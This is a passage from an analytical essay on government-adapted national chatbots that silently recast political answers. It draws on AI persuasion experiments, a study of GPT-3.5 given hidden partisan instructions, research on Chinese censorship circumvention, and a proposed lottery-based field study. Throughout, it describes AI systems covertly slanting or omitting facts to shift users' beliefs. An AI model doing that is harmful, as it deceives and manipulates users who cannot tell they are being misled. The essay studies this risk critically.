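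*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political conversation, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters they had coached disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12.

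Participants were about as likely to think a persuader had lied when a small share of its claims were inaccurate as when a large share were. A resident of the monarchy therefore can't rely on her own sense of when a chatbot is misleading her.

But the effects faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

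### Slanted answers that nobody announced

A national version would normally answer questions rather than campaign, and its users might not know it was slanted. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a study of 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant used GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told them beforehand that it might be slanted.

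They first used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable.

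In a second task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services. After consulting the conservative version, Democrats on average cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. After consulting the liberal version, Republicans on average cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for education by 5.0 points.

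About 54% of the people given a slanted version recognised the slant, but it appeared to shift their views as much as everyone else's. The sample was too small to rule out a modest protective effect from recognising it. The versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. Recasting the insult law without saying so relies on the same kind of emphasis.

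The hidden instructions were blunter than a cautious supplier would write, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. On subjects that liberals usually support, their neutral version moved people's views about as far as the liberal version did, so a global version may also influence beliefs.

Milder slants can also change beliefs. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events influenced readers' opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle but occurred even when the summaries were accurate.

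A government may also find it easier to unsettle its critics than to inspire its supporters. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that result from an experiment with GPT-4 and 1,968 people. If it holds for national versions, residents who oppose the insult law might become less sure of their position while its supporters stayed as they were, which could be enough for a ruler worried about protest.

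### What years of daily use might do

None of these experiments followed people who used a slanted chatbot every day for years. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose that recast answers move a resident's opinion of the insult law by one point a month, and that she keeps a fraction r of any earlier shift from one month to the next. Her total shift then approaches:

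Total = 1 / (1 − r)

If she keeps 40% each month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up, the total levels off at 1.7 points. If she keeps about 83%, as in the 2026 follow-up with its decline spread evenly over ten months, the total levels off at 5.7 points. The calculation assumes that the tenth recast answer moves her as much as the first, which is unlikely if it repeats the same claims. It also assumes that she asks about the law regularly.

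A resident who mostly wants recipes and help with emails might see a recast answer once a year. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 whether people would hold long political conversations with AI outside a survey.

However, participants in Britain went back to newspapers and friends unconnected with the experiment, which may have helped the effect fade. In the monarchy, the newspapers would repeat the chatbot's account, and a resident's friends would be using the same chatbot. Her opinion might shift less at first, because she would already have heard that account, but the shift might last longer.

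Persuasion experiments have another limit here, because they measure the effect of adding an argument, while the silent recasting also removes facts. The best evidence on how missing facts affect people comes from an experiment in China that gave participants access to those facts.

### Free access that students did not use

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018, published in the American Economic Review in 2019), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already had software for getting past China's internet blocks and randomly divided the rest, giving some of them such software free for 18 months. It was fast, took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month.

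Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of these students activated the software, while 86% of students who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Even regular users of the software spent their time on Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5% of them often visited foreign news sites.

Another group of students received the software and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters told them about blocked news sites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently, but the students did not respond. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of The New York Times' Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

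They kept reading after the payments stopped, and during the following year they read more when the site carried more stories that Chinese outlets had left out. When the free period ended, about 23% of this group paid to renew. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that trust in the government was 21.3% lower among the newly exposed students, who also knew more about censored events. The 2018 draft estimates that, across all the measures of knowledge and attitudes, the median student in the encouraged group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

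Chen and Yang conclude that interest was low because most students had underestimated what the blocked sites could offer them. Fear is a weaker explanation, since small payments would hardly have overcome it and students did not seem to be hiding their opinions. About 69% expressed distrust of the central government when asked directly, close to the roughly 70% estimated from a list experiment. These were elite students, a quarter of whom dropped out before the final survey, so other Chinese citizens might respond differently.

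### Censorship by inconvenience

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts gives a broader account of why censorship can work even when people can get around it. She argues that the Chinese government relies less on frightening ordinary readers than on "friction", which means making some information take a little more time, money or effort to reach. A slow connection is one example. Most people have no strong reason to bother, so they read something else. The government concentrates its direct controls on publishers and platforms, and an ordinary reader may hardly notice any restriction.

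The figures in Chen and Yang's paper fit her account. Some software for getting past the blocks was free, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought any. The authorities interrupted some of the cheaper services during events such as the national legislature's annual session. They could have done more, but usually left the services running.

Heavier restrictions can backfire. In September 2014, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people were in the habit of using. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users got software to restore their access and then visited other blocked sites for the first time, which exposed them to political information. So a government that wants people to keep using a national chatbot might do better to make the global version slightly worse than to ban it.

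### Whether residents would switch chatbots

OpenAI reportedly plans to keep offering the global version to UAE residents, which would be a real protection for anyone who wants another answer. But the Beijing students also had a free, fast alternative, and few of them used it for politics. The global version's availability is therefore weak evidence that most people would consult it about their government.

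A resident can find political information with less effort through a chatbot than through news sites. A student who used the software for YouTube still had to go to a separate site and look for political news, but someone who already uses the global version for work can ask about the insult law in the same window. Which chatbot people already have open probably matters most, and governments can influence that cheaply. They could link the national version to tax and health accounts, preinstall it on school tablets, or give it away while the full global version costs money.

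Malta's free subscriptions do no harm of this kind, because they are for the global version. If a government gave away a national version instead, people would have less reason to pay for a foreign chatbot, and in a small country the foreign company might eventually stop supporting the local language.

OpenAI's notices of omitted information could help, but the Beijing newsletters also told people that something was missing and where to find it, and reading did not rise until the quizzes began. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang says that "we need to tell people where to look", but his results suggest that telling them is not enough. A notice is better timed than a newsletter because it reaches people who have just asked the question. Visible censorship also sometimes attracts readers. Students who realised in April 2016 that China had blocked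 The Economist spent more time on it afterwards, but the silent recasting gives no such prompt.

### Pupils and people who need a permit

Some users cannot usefully switch to another model. Suppose an Estonian pupil has to use her school's chatbot for an essay on the events of 1940. She may have the global version on her phone, but if her teacher marks the essay by the curriculum, she has little reason to compare the two. She will also use the school's version for years, at an age when she knows little else about the subject. Her teachers can correct the chatbot's mistakes, which most adults have no one to do for them. Lessons about AI might also help. Fisher and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less open to influence, but the evidence was weak and only correlational.

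People have less choice of AI system when they use public services. A resident who needs a food import permit can ask any chatbot what the rules are, but only the government's system assesses her application. Keeping the global version available doesn't help her avoid that system, or the reported Emirati version if an official uses it to draft a letter to her.

A ministry could make people less dependent on its assistant without giving it up. It could limit the assistant to the ministry's own services and refer questions about politics or history elsewhere. It could also keep a counter staffed by human officials and label letters that an adapted model helped write. These measures would cost little compared with the model.

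### Open-weight models and control

Albergotti argues that governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so restrictions sometimes fail, and users can write prompts that bypass them. He also expects open-weight models to become small enough to run on smartphones. Opposition groups could then share versions trained to question authoritarian rulers, which would run without a company's server or government permission.

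The argument about open-weight models is the best of these. A model stored on a phone leaves no record on a company's server, and no later change in policy can alter it. Small models can also be persuasive. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model with 8 billion parameters, had a second model pick the most persuasive of its draft replies, and raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. But a ministry can use this method too, and with more computers than a dissident has.

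Governments can also require people to use approved models or prohibit the alternatives, as Ball and Hackemann point out. China, for example, blocks Hugging Face. Residents who do get an open-weight model may find that it has little information about their country's courts, or that it carries another government's restrictions. Without web search, it will also lack information about recent events, such as a trial held last month.

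The comparison with social media supports Albergotti less than he suggests. To censor a social network, a government has to deal with what millions of people write, whereas a commercial chatbot's answers come from one company, and a single instruction can affect them all. Users of a social network also see one another's posts and may notice when some vanish. Chatbot conversations are private, so a resident cannot easily discover that someone abroad got a fuller answer.

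Albergotti is probably right that no government can block access to every model. Roberts's work suggests that a government doesn't need to, as long as most people don't bother to look for alternatives. Albergotti expects plenty of business from customers who want to be more productive and have no interest in asking politically sensitive questions, and those customers would stay with the default model.

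A determined minority will still avoid the national model, and it may include the journalists and lawyers who matter most. How far their knowledge would spread is uncertain. In Beijing, a student whose roommate had read about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to inform the whole student body at existing levels of access, but would be enough if every student received both access and encouragement.

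### A field study of influence and avoidance

Records of real conversations would show how people use a national version, but not how it affects them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying AI use over time, notes that such records are more realistic than laboratory tests but are not designed to identify causes, and that companies own most of them. A better study would assign people at random, as Chen and Yang did, and run for at least two years.

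A government about to introduce a national version could give out the first accounts by lottery. Researchers would then follow four groups:

| Group | What its members receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | A place on the waiting list; they keep using whatever they used before |
| 2 | The national version |
| 3 | The national version and a free account on the global version |
| 4 | The same as group 3, plus four months of small payments for quizzes that require the global version |

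Every few months, the researchers would test what people knew about both customs and the government's conduct, ask for their opinions, and record which sources they used. If groups 1 and 2 still held the same beliefs after two years, the national version would not have changed people's beliefs. If group 2 had drifted towards the official line and group 3 had not, the national version would influence beliefs, but access to an alternative would be enough to protect people. The worrying result would be if group 3 drifted as far as group 2 and only group 4 stayed close to group 1, because the national version would then be changing the beliefs of people who were free to avoid it.

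The study would have to be large. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference requires about 2,450 people per group to complete the study. With a dropout rate like the one in Beijing, researchers would need to recruit about 3,200 per group. A study in schools would need even more participants, because classmates share what they learn and researchers would have to assign whole schools instead of individual pupils.

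Political pressure could also stop the study. Under severe pressure, Chen and Yang ended recruitment early at one of their two universities. They promised participants that they would erase the survey data if officials demanded it. Researchers studying a national chatbot would need to make at least the same promise and store their records outside the country, because a list of who asked what about the ruler would be more dangerous than anything in the answers.
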